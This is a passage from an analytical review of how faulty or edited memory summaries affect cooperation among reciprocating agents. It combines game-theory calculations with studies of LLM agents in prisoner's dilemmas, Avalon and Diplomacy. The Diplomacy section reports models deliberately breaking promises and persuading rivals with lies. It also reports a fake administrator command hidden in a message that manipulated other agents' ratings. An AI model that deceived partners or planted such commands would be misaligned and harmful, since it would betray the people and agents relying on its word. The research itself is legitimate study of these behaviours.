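Only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects the long-run result, so two players whose error rates are both 0.1 percent also end up cooperating half the time. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) similarly found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. The payoff of 2.25 matches a result in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997). When two tit-for-tat players make occasional errors, all four outcomes become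 equally common, and their payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 average 2.25.

More accurate records still slow the decline in cooperation. The distance from the long-run share is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b* each round. If players start from full cooperation and both error rates are 2 percent, cooperation falls halfway to the long-run level in about 17 rounds. At 0.1 percent, this takes about 350 rounds, and players still cooperate 98 percent of the time after 20 rounds. Errors this rare would have little effect on agents that deal with each other only a few dozen times.

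### How a partner can exploit missed defections

Missed defections do little harm between tit-for-tat players because neither tries to exploit them, but other partners might. Suppose Alder plays tit-for-tat, misses defections at rate *a* and never records a false one. Birch wants the highest average payoff and cares about later rounds as much as the present one. Because Alder looks back only one round, Birch needs to compare only three plans.

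| Birch's plan | Birch's average payoff | Beats steady cooperation if |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | – |
| Alternate defection and cooperation | (5 + 3*a*)/2 | *a* > 1/3 |
| Always defect | 1 + 4*a* | *a* > 1/2 |

When Birch alternates between cooperating and defecting, it earns 5 each time it defects, because Alder cooperates in response to Birch's cooperation the round before. In the next round, Birch cooperates while Alder responds to the defection. Birch then earns 3 if Alder missed the defection, which happens with probability *a*, and 0 if Alder recorded it, for an average of 3*a*. When Birch always defects, it earns 5 if Alder missed the previous defection and 1 otherwise, for an average of 5*a* + (1 − *a*) per round.

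The records that miss 30 percent of defections, which did so well among reciprocators, are thus just below the point where alternating between cooperation and defection earns more than constant cooperation. If the records missed 60 percent, Birch would earn 3.4 per round by always defecting, and Alder would earn 0.4. With a perfect record, tit-for-tat ensures that both players earn the same in the long run, whatever the partner does. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) notes that this guarantee generally fails when players misread moves.

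False defections make exploitation more tempting, because steady cooperation earns less when Alder sometimes punishes it. The thresholds fall to (1 − 2*b*)/3 for alternation and (2 − 3*b*)/4 for constant defection, or about 27 and 43 percent when *b* is 10 percent.

A shorter future has a similar effect. If another round follows with probability *w*, Birch has no reason to exploit Alder as long as

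*w*(1 − *a*) ≥ 2/3

With a perfect record, this is the condition from the first section, *w* ≥ 2/3. Axelrod (2000) gives the condition for payoffs in general in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*. A missed defection affects Birch's incentives just as a game that ends before Alder can retaliate does. At *w* = 0.9, if Alder's records miss more than about 26 percent of defections, Birch does better by alternating than by always cooperating.

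### Forgiving by accident and on purpose

A missed defection works much like forgiveness. Game theorists describe a *reactive strategy* by two probabilities: *p*, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and *q*, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls *p* reciprocity and *q* forgiveness. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0). If defections are recorded as cooperation with probability *a*, and cooperation as defection with probability *b*, a tit-for-tat player behaves like (1 − *b*, *a*). *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010) gives a general formula for two reactive players, and with these values it again yields a long-run cooperation rate of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

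*Generous tit-for-tat* is (1, *q*) with *q* above 0. It always returns cooperation and forgives some defections at random. Molander showed that a certain amount of unconditional generosity repairs the damage from noise without exposing a player to exploitation. For any payoffs, with *T* for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for being exploited, *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) gives the amount of generosity as

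*q* = min{(2*R* − *S* − *T*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, the same thresholds as before. It makes no difference to Birch whether Alder forgave a defection or never knew about it.

The same source describes a 1992 computer experiment in which Nowak and Sigmund let 100 reactive strategies compete in a population where successful strategies spread. The strategies closest to constant defection spread first, while reciprocating strategies almost vanished. A strategy close to tit-for-tat then became common, until generous tit-for-tat replaced it and drove every other strategy to extinction.

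An agent can also forgive on purpose while its records are faulty. Suppose it forgives a share *g* of the defections it records. A real defection then goes unanswered with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*g*, and a cooperative act provokes retaliation with probability *b*(1 − *g*). These take the place of *a* and *b* in the earlier formula. If both players forgive a quarter of recorded defections, the results change considerably:

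| *a* | *b* | Cooperation without forgiveness | Cooperation with *g* = 1/4 | Can a partner gain by alternating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 50% | 95% | No |
| 2% | 10% | 17% | 78% | No |
| 30% | 2% | 94% | 97% | Yes |

Forgiveness restores cooperation in the first two cases. In the third, it increases cooperation very little and raises the share of unanswered defections to 47.5 percent, well above the safe limit. If we ignore false defections, an agent whose records miss 2 percent of defections can safely forgive about 32 percent of the rest, but one whose records miss 30 percent can forgive only about 5 percent. An agent that doesn't know how many defections its summarizer leaves out therefore can't tell how many it can safely forgive.

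Bendor's *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1993) also finds a sharp trade-off between cooperating and being hard to exploit when players cannot monitor each other perfectly. Signorino's *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty* (1996) examines noise that runs mainly in one direction. Positive noise helped forgiving strategies escape feuds but also exposed them to exploitation, while negative noise made easily provoked strategies retaliate.

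### Why contrition cannot repair a false record

Unlike generosity, *contrite tit-for-tat*, which Sugden proposed in a 1986 book, takes into account who was at fault. It gives each player a good or bad *standing*. A player that defects without cause falls into bad standing and recovers by cooperating. A player in good standing can defect against one in bad standing and keep its good standing. The strategy cooperates unless it is in good standing and its partner is not.

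This works very well if Birch defects by mistake. Birch falls into bad standing and cooperates in the next round, while Alder retaliates once. Both are then in good standing, and cooperation resumes.

The repair requires both players to agree that Birch was at fault. Boerlijst and colleagues traced what happens when the players disagree because one contrite player misreads a cooperative act as a defection. In this version, Alder makes that error in round 2.

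| Round | Alder | Birch | According to Alder's record | According to Birch's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Nobody is at fault | Nobody is at fault |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Birch defected without cause | Nobody is at fault |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | Alder retaliated fairly, and the matter is closed | Alder defected without cause |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | Birch defected without cause again | Birch retaliated fairly, and the matter is closed |
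| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | Alder retaliated fairly, and the matter is closed | Alder defected without cause again |

The players go on like this until another error interrupts them, each earning 5 and 0 in turn, or 2.5 on average. Neither sees a reason to show contrition, because each believes, according to its own record, that the other started it.

Contrition also requires a long memory. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that no fixed number of remembered moves can replace the standings. In a long exchange of retaliations, only the player that began it is in bad standing, and a player that remembers only recent moves cannot tell which one that was. An agent relying on a summary that keeps the last few refusals but omits the original breach would also be unable to tell who started the conflict.

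Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous tit-for-tat does very well among players that have not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat does even better among players that have. But their noise consisted of random errors in carrying out a choice, not errors in the record of it. The result for contrition should not carry over to faulty summaries, because contrition depends on players agreeing about who was at fault. The result for generosity probably does, since forgiving at random requires no such agreement. In Kollock's 1993 simulations, which *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996) discusses, players misperceived each other's acts, and forgiving strategies beat an eye for an eye.

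A rule called *Pavlov* can repair a misperception without assigning blame. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and defects otherwise. If Alder misreads a cooperative act as a defection, it defects in the next round. Both players then see different moves and defect, and because those moves match, both cooperate again in the following round. But Pavlov cooperates every other round with a partner that always defects. That partner earns 5 and 1 in turn, averaging 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. Wu and Axelrod found that Pavlov is not robust.

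Boerlijst and colleagues propose a more cautious version of Pavlov, *Prudent Pavlov*, which returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It recovers from both kinds of error, and a constant defector can exploit it only every third round, earning an average of about 2.3 per round. It keeps a marker for its own defections but not for its partner's standing, so it needs much less conflict history than contrition does.

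### When a false entry stays in the summary

In all these calculations, an error affects one move and then disappears. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (Yi, Baek and Choi, 2016) shows how much this helps. Its strategy plays tit-for-tat until it makes a mistake, then does the opposite of its partner's last move until mutual cooperation returns or the partner defects twice in a row. The strategy remembers only two rounds, so if a player misreads a move, the two players' memories differ for two rounds and then match again. Yi and colleagues conclude that cooperation withstands misperceptions if they are much rarer than the errors in carrying out moves that help the players return to cooperation.

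An agent's summary does not expire in this way. A false line such as "Birch broke its promise" will be in Alder's prompt again tomorrow and the day after. An agent that looks only at Birch's latest act might ignore the line, but an agent that weighs the whole record will count it every time.

The extreme case is *Grim Trigger*, which cooperates until it records a defection and then never cooperates again. The table gives the total payoffs over the 100 rounds after a single false entry about Birch. Birch plays tit-for-tat with an accurate record, and nobody makes another error.

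| How Alder treats the entry | Alder's total | Birch's total |
|---|---|---|
| There is no false entry | 300 | 300 |
| Retaliates once, then copies Birch's latest move | 250 | 250 |
| Never forgives | 104 | 99 |

The unforgiving Alder earns 5 points in the first round, when Birch still cooperates, and both earn 1 in each of the other 99. If both players forgave a quarter of recorded defections and Alder read the false entry only once, Alder would lose less than half a point on average over all 100 rounds, and Birch less than three points.

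Such an entry is also likely to appear eventually. If *b* is 2 percent, the chance that Alder's record of a faithful partner is still clean after *n* rounds is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half after 35 rounds and to 13 percent after 100. Missed defections end feuds between tit-for-tat players, but they do not help here because they do not remove an existing entry.

Grim Trigger did badly even without noise. In Axelrod's two tournaments, it came 7th out of 14 in the first and 52nd out of 62 in the second, where it finished last among the 39 strategies that never defected first. Other strategies sometimes defected to test their opponent, and Grim Trigger then defected for the rest of the game, so mutual cooperation never resumed.

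A long memory has advantages, though. Grim Trigger can sustain cooperation under less favorable conditions than any other strategy, because its punishment is as large as possible. It is also hard to exploit when some defections go unrecorded. If Alder's summarizer misses half of all defections, independently, the chance that Birch can defect five times without leaving an entry is only about 3 percent, and one recorded defection permanently ends the exploitation. Lasting entries therefore protect an agent from dishonest partners, but a false entry ends its cooperation with an honest one.

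Most agents presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose Birch always cooperates, and Alder defects whenever its summary contains a false entry about Birch. A new entry appears with probability *b* in each round when there is none, and a later rewriting removes an existing one with probability *r* per round. In the long run, Alder defects in a share of rounds equal to

*b*/(*b* + *r*)

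If *b* is 2 percent and an entry lasts 50 rounds on average (*r* = 2 percent), Alder defects half the time against a partner that has never done anything wrong. If each error affected only one move, Alder would defect 2 percent of the time.

Random forgiveness is much weaker here, because Alder has to forgive the same entry every round. Forgiving a quarter of the time reduces its defections from 50 to 37.5 percent of rounds. Removing false entries sooner works better, and if they lasted 5 rounds instead of 50, Alder would defect in about 9 percent of rounds. Even the careless omissions described earlier could help remove them, although they would delete true entries too.

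### Which distortions do the damage

The five distortions affect these error rates in different ways.

| Distortion | Effect on the record | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A defection is missing, or softened until it no longer counts as one | Raises *a* | Helps reciprocators end feuds, but invites exploitation if it happens often |
| An apology or a return favor is missing | Raises *b* or keeps an old defection current | Prolongs a feud |
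| A small lapse becomes a serious breach | Raises *b* | Starts a feud |
| The summary contains an invented defection | Raises *b* | Starts a feud |
| A real defection goes down under the wrong name | Raises *a* for the culprit and *b* for an innocent agent | Lets one agent off and starts a feud with another |

Softening or exaggeration that leaves a defection recognizable as one belongs in none of these rows, because it makes no difference to strict tit-for-tat.

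Among agents that reciprocate, false accusations are the main danger. Missed defections are often useful, but that depends on who else is in the group. A population of tit-for-tat players benefits from a summarizer that omits defections until an agent joins that looks for gaps in its partners' records.

That member may not need to search for long, because real omissions are unlikely to be random. Suppose a summarizer records every deleted file but omits 60 percent of missed deadlines, and the two are equally common. The average missed-defection rate is 30 percent, which looks safe. But a partner that defects only by missing deadlines has 60 percent of its defections omitted and earns 3.4 per round. A partner can also influence the record directly, for instance by offering a plausible excuse. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* treats misreading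 defection as cooperation as a separate type of error, partly because defectors have an incentive to misrepresent what they did.

The thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 also come from the payoffs. In a game where the giver of a favor loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, the formula for generous tit-for-tat limits forgiveness to 2/3 of defections. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) derives the same limit for how often a player that remembers two rounds can forgive two defections in a row. Agents can therefore tolerate much worse records than the standard payoffs suggest when their favors take little from the giver and help the receiver a lot.

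Timing also matters, because agents in a shared project often take turns asking for help, whereas the players in these models move at the same time. Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, shows that when tit-for-tat players take turns, a single error leads to constant mutual defection, whereas simultaneous players would alternate between cooperating and defecting. With both error rates at 2 percent, players who take turns would still cooperate half the time, but their average payoff would be about 2, compared with 2.25 for simultaneous players. Pavlov recovers quickly in the simultaneous game but gets stuck in a repeating cycle when players take turns.

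The biggest unknown is still the size of *a* and *b*, and experiments on lost rules show how much depends on it. Salle and colleagues found that summaries of coding sessions dropped 19 percent of users' constraints and contradicted about 1 percent. If those were the rates for missed and false defections, tit-for-tat agents would cooperate about 95 percent of the time, and no partner could gain by defecting. Wang and colleagues found that summaries lost 83 percent of planted instructions. If summaries missed defections at that rate, a partner that always defected would earn about 4.3 per round, and an agent that relied on its summary could do almost nothing to discourage it.

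## How do AI agents behave when their record of past defections is changed?

Agents behave differently when someone edits their record, but the size of the effect seems to differ between the two most direct experiments. In one, researchers replaced most of a hostile history with invented cooperation, and four of five models cooperated far more. In the other, researchers deleted an opponent's defections from the record, and the agents kept defecting much as before. That opponent defected in every round whatever the agents did, which probably explains much of the difference.

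Both experiments used software to edit a list of moves. In other studies, agents played from notes they wrote themselves, which is closer to how long-running agents work, but the researchers did not compare the notes with the log.

### A history of invented cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play repeated games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the players could see. Longer records lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92 percent with two visible rounds to 21 percent with 80.

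A long record might do harm because of its length or because it contains more defections. To find out which, the researchers used a trust game with 80 visible rounds. Each player earns 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. In one of the two roles, a player can earn 20 by defecting against a cooperator, who then gets nothing. The players knew there was a 99 percent chance of another round. In the altered version, the software replaced the oldest 78 rounds with rounds of mutual cooperation and left the last two unchanged.

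The table shows how often the players cooperated, in percent.

| Model | 80 true rounds | Only the last 2 true rounds | 78 invented rounds, then 2 true ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 |

Mistral-7B gained 11 points and still defected more than half the time, so Liu and colleagues overstate its result when they describe this as a substantial recovery in all five models. The gains must still come from the content of the histories, because the true and invented ones covered the same number of rounds.

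The middle column comes from the experiment on memory length. It helps to separate two things that the invented history does at once, which are to remove old defections and to add a long run of good behavior. For the two Llama models, each accounts for about half of the gain. GPT-OSS-20B gained 25 points when the old rounds disappeared and only 8 more when invented cooperation took their place. (The comparison is rough, because a two-round history also makes the prompt shorter.)

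The effect faded quickly as the model saw more true rounds. Gemma-3-12B cooperated 84 percent of the time with 2 true rounds, 46 percent with 10, 25 percent with 20 and 11 percent with 40. With 40 true rounds, half of its record was still invented, but it cooperated hardly more than it did with the true record. The true rounds are the players' own latest moves, so a wider window keeps each new defection in view for longer and gives it more chances to provoke another. A summary that plays down old quarrels may therefore change little if the agent also sees a long stretch of recent chat that includes new ones.

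Both players received the invented history, apparently from the start of play, so the experiment is better evidence that a friendly record can prevent a feud than that it can end one.

### A record pushed to extremes

A second test by Liu and colleagues more closely resembles exaggeration. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gets 2 extra points and the other loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.

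The software again replaced 78 of 80 rounds. In one version, the invented rounds contained only claims of 5. In the other, the software drew rounds from the actual mix of claims and moved each claim to the nearer extreme, so that 3 became 2 and 4 became 5. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42 percent of the time with the all-5 history and 3 percent with the polarized one. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 52 and 29 percent. The two Llama models almost always cooperated in both versions.

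Replacing the true history with the extreme one raised cooperation from 17 to 29 percent in Mistral-7B and from 35 to 94 percent in Gemma-3-12B, and left it at 3 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. This makes sense because the recoding exaggerates cooperation as well as defection. For example, a claim of 4, which undercuts a partner who claims 5, becomes full cooperation. Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit signs of defection depress cooperation in some models. That holds when the extreme history is compared with the ideal history, but the true history is a better baseline for judging the effect of exaggeration.

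So the test provides little evidence about a summary whose only distortion is to make a partner look worse than it was. The researchers also didn't add a false defection to a cooperative partner's record, the error that game theory predicts will be most damaging among agents that reciprocate.

### Deleting the defections

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues changed the record in the middle of a game. Four models from OpenAI and Google each played 20 rounds against a scripted opponent that always defected. After 14 rounds, the software deleted the opponent's defections from the record, cut the record to the last 3 or 7 rounds, or left it unchanged. Half of the agents never saw any record, which makes them a useful control group.

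The table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, from the first 14 rounds to the last six.

| Change to the record | All agents | Agents with a record | Agents without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.36 | −10.02 | −0.69 |
| Opponent's defections deleted | −5.06 | −4.17 | −5.95 |
| Only the last 3 rounds kept | −4.37 | −7.04 | −1.69 |
| Only the last 7 rounds kept | −7.04 | −9.23 | −4.86 |

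Monoli and colleagues report that cooperation fell by 5.06 points after the evidence of defections was erased and by 5.36 points when the record was left unchanged. These figures do not support their claim that erasing the evidence deepens the collapse of cooperation.

The agents with a record seemed to benefit from the deletion, as their cooperation fell by about 6 points less than in the control, but a difference of this size could easily be chance. Each figure in the last two columns comes from only 24 games, and the agents without a record differed from their control by about 5 points in the opposite direction, even though the software had nothing to delete from their prompts.

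Most of the general decline in cooperation after round 14 comes from including the first round in the average before the change. Agents with a record almost all cooperated in the first round, before they had seen the opponent play, and almost all defected from the second round on. They cooperated 16.8 percent of the time over the first 14 rounds, but only about 10.4 percent if the first round is excluded. In the last six rounds, they cooperated about 9.2 percent of the time.

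The deletion evidently did not make the agents behave as they had at the beginning either. The opponent had defected in every round, so deleting its defections must have left the record almost empty, as it was then. If the agents had cooperated again in response, even for one round, their average cooperation rate over the last six rounds would have risen by around 17 points. The difference from the control was at most about a third of that.

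One reason may be that the agents could still read their own reflections. In half of the games, the agents wrote reflections on their play, such as a note that the opponent kept defecting and that they had to protect themselves. These stayed in later prompts when the software deleted the moves. In games with reflections, cooperation fell by 9.3 points after the deletion and by 7.8 points in the control. In games without them, it fell by 0.8 points after the deletion and by 2.9 points in the control. This pattern fits the idea that a written judgment can still affect an agent's play after the evidence for it is deleted, but the differences are again small enough to be noise.

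The idea is worth testing on a larger scale, because a summary can keep a line such as "Birch cannot be trusted" long after dropping the events that led to it.

### Why invention and deletion gave different results

An agent shown 78 rounds of invented cooperation has good reason to expect more cooperation. Deleting the defections instead leaves it with an empty record and no reason to expect anything in particular, so it must rely on its habits, its instructions or whatever other notes remain.

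The partner matters at least as much. In the trust game, the partner was another copy of the model and could return a friendly move, which added a true entry to the record. The scripted opponent in the amnesia experiment punished every attempt to make peace. An agent was therefore right to keep defecting against it, though Monoli and colleagues treat a return to cooperation as recovery.

Any change in behavior also had little time to build up. The amnesia games had six rounds left when the software edited the record, whereas the trust games ran for up to 500.

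The column for two visible rounds in the trust game suggests that the partner is the more important difference. Those agents couldn't see their old defections either, and no invented cooperation replaced them, yet four of the five models cooperated 25 to 44 points more often than with 80 visible rounds. Forgetting can evidently help when the partner can respond. But these agents had short memories from the first round, so they may never have had a feud to forget. A cleaner test would delete the defections halfway through a feud between two responsive agents and let them play a few hundred more rounds.

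### What the reader brings to the record

Two agents can act very differently after reading similar histories. In the amnesia experiment, four models faced the same opponent, which never cooperated. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 46 percent of the first 14 rounds and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 43 percent, compared with 9 percent for o4-mini and 4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

Liu and colleagues found that when models could see 80 past rounds, several mentioned defection in up to about 90 percent of their written reasoning but still cooperated at a high rate. They infer that these models notice the past defections and override them. This may be partly true, but a model can also mention defection as something that might happen. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of a game in which three players pay into a common pot, so there was no defection in its record to override. After 80 rounds of unbroken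 cooperation in the traveler's dilemma, Llama-4-Scout-17B still worked out how its partner might retaliate if it lowered its own claim.

Writing out its reasoning before it answers can change how often a model cooperates. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 7 percent of rounds when it reasoned first and in all of them when it had to answer at once. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model list old defections and use them to justify new ones. But Gemma-3-12B did better in the same game when it reasoned. When it answered at once, it earned barely more than 4 points per round, which means almost constant mutual defection.

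The researchers also left the record unchanged and trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds. Its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35 to 100 percent. About 98 percent of such examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may have learned more about cooperating than about looking ahead. The reported games were between copies of the same model, so they don't show whether the trained model would still retaliate against a defector. If it wouldn't, it would be as easy to exploit as an agent whose record omits every defection.

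An agent's instructions can matter as much as its training. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on a simulated plane, where they moved around and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors. Each agent saw up to three of its most recent meetings with each neighbor. In one condition, the prompt also gave each agent personality scores for traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism.

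| Past meetings visible | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

More memory reduced cooperation whether or not the agents had personalities, but remembering a single meeting reduced it far more when they did. Hishiki and colleagues think the least agreeable and most neurotic agents defect early and spread distrust to the rest. The study cannot show how different models respond to the same history, because the researchers have withdrawn their results for a second model until they can validate them.

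Hishiki and colleagues also scored the tone of sentences in which the agents referred to the past. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average fell from +0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with a memory of three meetings, and it fell in the first 30 steps of the simulation too. They conclude that the model interprets its memory more negatively as the memory grows. But an agent that sees more meetings has more defections to report, and an accurate report of a defection sounds negative. To separate tone from content, they would have to give every agent the same history.

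Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, kept the facts fixed and changed their form. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and the prompt gave the true history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. This is probably the nearest thing to a direct comparison between a summary and a log, although the agents always had the full list of moves as well. The largest difference in cooperation between any two formats was 6 points for GPT-5.2, 3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. It was 14 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that model's results varied so much that this could be chance.

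By contrast, GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98 to 23 percent when Ye and colleagues rewrote the description of its character in a fuller style but kept the same strategic persona. If these results carry over to summaries, reordering a conflict history without dropping any events should do little harm, while a careless description of Alder's character could do a lot.

### Avalon from memory

In the experiments so far, software wrote the record, but in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), the agents wrote their own. GPT-5.1 agents repeatedly played the board game Avalon, in which a few players are secretly traitors. The group sends small teams on missions, and a traitor on the team can sabotage the mission anonymously. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role, assessed their own play, and wrote a brief observation about every other player. In the next game, each agent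 saw its last three self-assessments and all its observations so far, but no transcript.

The agents used these notes. In a series of 50 games between the same five players, Ellawela counted 105 remarks that cited earlier games. The two players with the most praise in the notes after 20 games were on teams 46 percent more often in the remaining games than the two with the least praise.

This is a correlation, and luck may explain some of it. The agents drew new roles at random for every game, and their notes mostly praised players who had drawn loyal roles. The agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was loyal and never after games in which he was a traitor. A player could therefore get a good reputation by drawing loyal roles early, and get picked for more teams by drawing them again later.

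Because roles in Avalon are assigned at random, a past betrayal is also a poor guide to the next game. Some agents recognized this. By game 35, Bob was warning that "anchoring off past games can be a trap", and Eve wanted to avoid pairs that the group had trusted before. These agents did not openly hold lasting grudges over recorded betrayals. That is sensible when the game assigns the traitor's role, but the same forgiveness might be a mistake in a shared project, where a partner chooses whether to keep its word.

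Ellawela also ran 60 games with notes and 60 without, at various group sizes. The traitors won 40 of the games with notes and 48 of the games without. The notes may have helped the loyal players, but a gap of eight games is weak evidence.

The study does not establish whether the notes were accurate. An agent that wrote "Bob was evil this game" had just seen the roles, so it was probably right about Bob's role. Its account of his behavior is less certain because the agent already knew his role when it wrote it. If Bob was a traitor, the agent could easily have reinterpreted his earlier silence as "subtle". Ellawela saved the discussions as well as the notes, so a later study could compare them.

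### Promises in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a better setting for studying broken promises. Its seven players negotiate in private and then submit their orders simultaneously, so any of them can promise help and attack instead. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the game.

After each round of negotiation, an agent summarizes what the players agreed, states which agreements it means to honor and rates every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. The agent is told that it will not see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders, so its summary must include whatever its "future self" needs. However, a general template for later prompts has a slot for the round's messages, so the agent may still see some of them. The setup closely resembles one in which an agent summarizes a log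 and then acts on the summary.

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises from the messages, and another judged from the next orders whether the model had kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises on average and Kimi-K2 broke 51 percent, with the other two in between. The kind of promise made a large difference:

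| Promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| To stay out of a conflict | 10–30% |
| Not to attack, or to protect | 19–49% |
| To join an attack | 60–78% |
| To support another power's move | 66–76% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models are being strategic, keeping promises that demand little of them and breaking those that would limit their freedom. Forgetting would produce much the same pattern. An agent that has forgotten a promise to stay out of a conflict may still keep it by doing nothing, but one that has forgotten a promise to support a partner's move is unlikely to keep it by accident. Incompetence would also produce a similar pattern, because support orders are complicated, the weaker models rarely used them, and a failure to act counted as a broken promise.

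The summaries could help distinguish these explanations. If a summary records both the agreement to support Italy and an intention to break it, the agent betrayed Italy on purpose. If the summary omits the agreement, the summarizer may have lost it. If the summary records the agreement and an intention to keep it, the agent probably failed to write a valid order. Duffy and colleagues judged promises only from messages and orders, so their betrayal rates combine all three cases.

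Duffy and colleagues describe a game in which Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it pulled back two armies, and offered to discuss a demilitarized zone if it did. Italy complied. A year and a half later in game time, France invaded. Duffy and colleagues call this calculated betrayal and quote France's diary, where it wrote that an army in Tuscany "is positioned to threaten Italy" and could move on Rome. The quoted lines do not mention the agreement, so it is hard to tell from the outside whether France decided to break it or no longer had it in mind.

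As a power conquered more territory, nearly every model rated the other players as less friendly, although their opinions of it stayed more neutral. An agent about to attack its neighbors has a motive to see them as enemies, so its rating may reflect its plans more than anything the neighbors did. That rating is still in the prompt when the agent chooses its next orders.

An agent can also improve its rating by persuading the others. In another experiment, the researchers set up a position in which all the other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told Turkey to win them over. Mistral-Small played the other powers. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator command hidden in a message changed the ratings more than twice as much as any honest or dishonest argument. Turkey's past conduct was the same in every case, so its message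 alone changed the ratings. The experiment ended with the negotiations, so it does not show whether the other powers then treated Turkey better.

### From summary error to retaliation

No published study appears to test the full sequence, in which a model misreports a defection while summarizing a real conflict and an agent then retaliates, or fails to retaliate, because of the error. Chen tested a similar sequence for company rules by pairing different summarizers with different acting models. For defections, the experiments with edited logs measure how agents respond to a false record that software wrote, and the games with self-written notes don't count the errors in those notes.

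It takes only a little arithmetic to see why both halves are necessary. Let *h* be the probability that an agent defects after it reads of a defection, and *k* the probability that it defects after it reads of cooperation. With a missed-defection rate of *a*, the agent answers a real defection with probability

(1 − *a*)*h* + *ak*

With *h* = 90 percent, *k* = 10 percent and *a* = 30 percent, the agent retaliates 66 percent of the time, 24 points less than it would with an accurate summary. If *h* were only 20 percent, the difference would be 3 points. False defections have the opposite effect. With *h* back at 90 percent and a false-defection rate of 5 percent, the first agent defects against an innocent partner 14 percent of the time instead of 10.

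The summarizer's errors and the agent's responses have to be measured on the same events. Taking *a* from a study of summaries and *h* and *k* from a study of games could give a badly wrong result. A summarizer may mostly omit minor defections that the agent would have let pass anyway, in which case its errors would matter less than the formula suggests. They would matter more if it tended to omit defections that look harmless at the time but turn out to do serious damage.

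The Diplomacy software would suit such a test because it can replay a single moment of a game many times. Duffy and colleagues put the cost of 120 replays at under 10 dollars. An experimenter could pick a moment just after a betrayal and have the victim choose its orders using its own summary in some replays and the full messages in others. In a third set of replays, the victim could use the same summary with only the account of the betrayal corrected. If the victim retaliates at different rates with the original and corrected summaries, the error in the original caused the difference.

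## What happens when agents hold different accounts of the same conflict?

Each agent in a society keeps its own summary, and two summaries can disagree about who wronged whom. Both sides of a quarrel may then retaliate, each believing it was wronged, while the other agents have to decide whom to believe. Comparing accounts can settle the disagreement, but it can also leave the whole group with the wrong version.

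### How both sides can believe they are retaliating

In another invented example, Alder and Birch both follow contrite tit-for-tat, so each answers an unprovoked offense once and accepts a refusal it has earned. On Monday, Birch skips a review it promised Alder, and Birch's summary leaves this out.

| Day | What happens | According to Alder's summary | According to Birch's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
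| Monday | Birch skips the review. | Birch broke a promise. | No entry |
| Tuesday | Alder refuses to share test data with Birch. | Alder answered Monday's offense, and the matter is closed. | Alder refused without cause. |
| Wednesday | Birch refuses to fix a bug for Alder. | Birch refused without cause. | Birch answered Tuesday's offense, and the matter is closed. |
| Thursday | Alder refuses to test Birch's page. | Alder answered Wednesday's offense, and the matter is closed. | Alder refused without cause again. |

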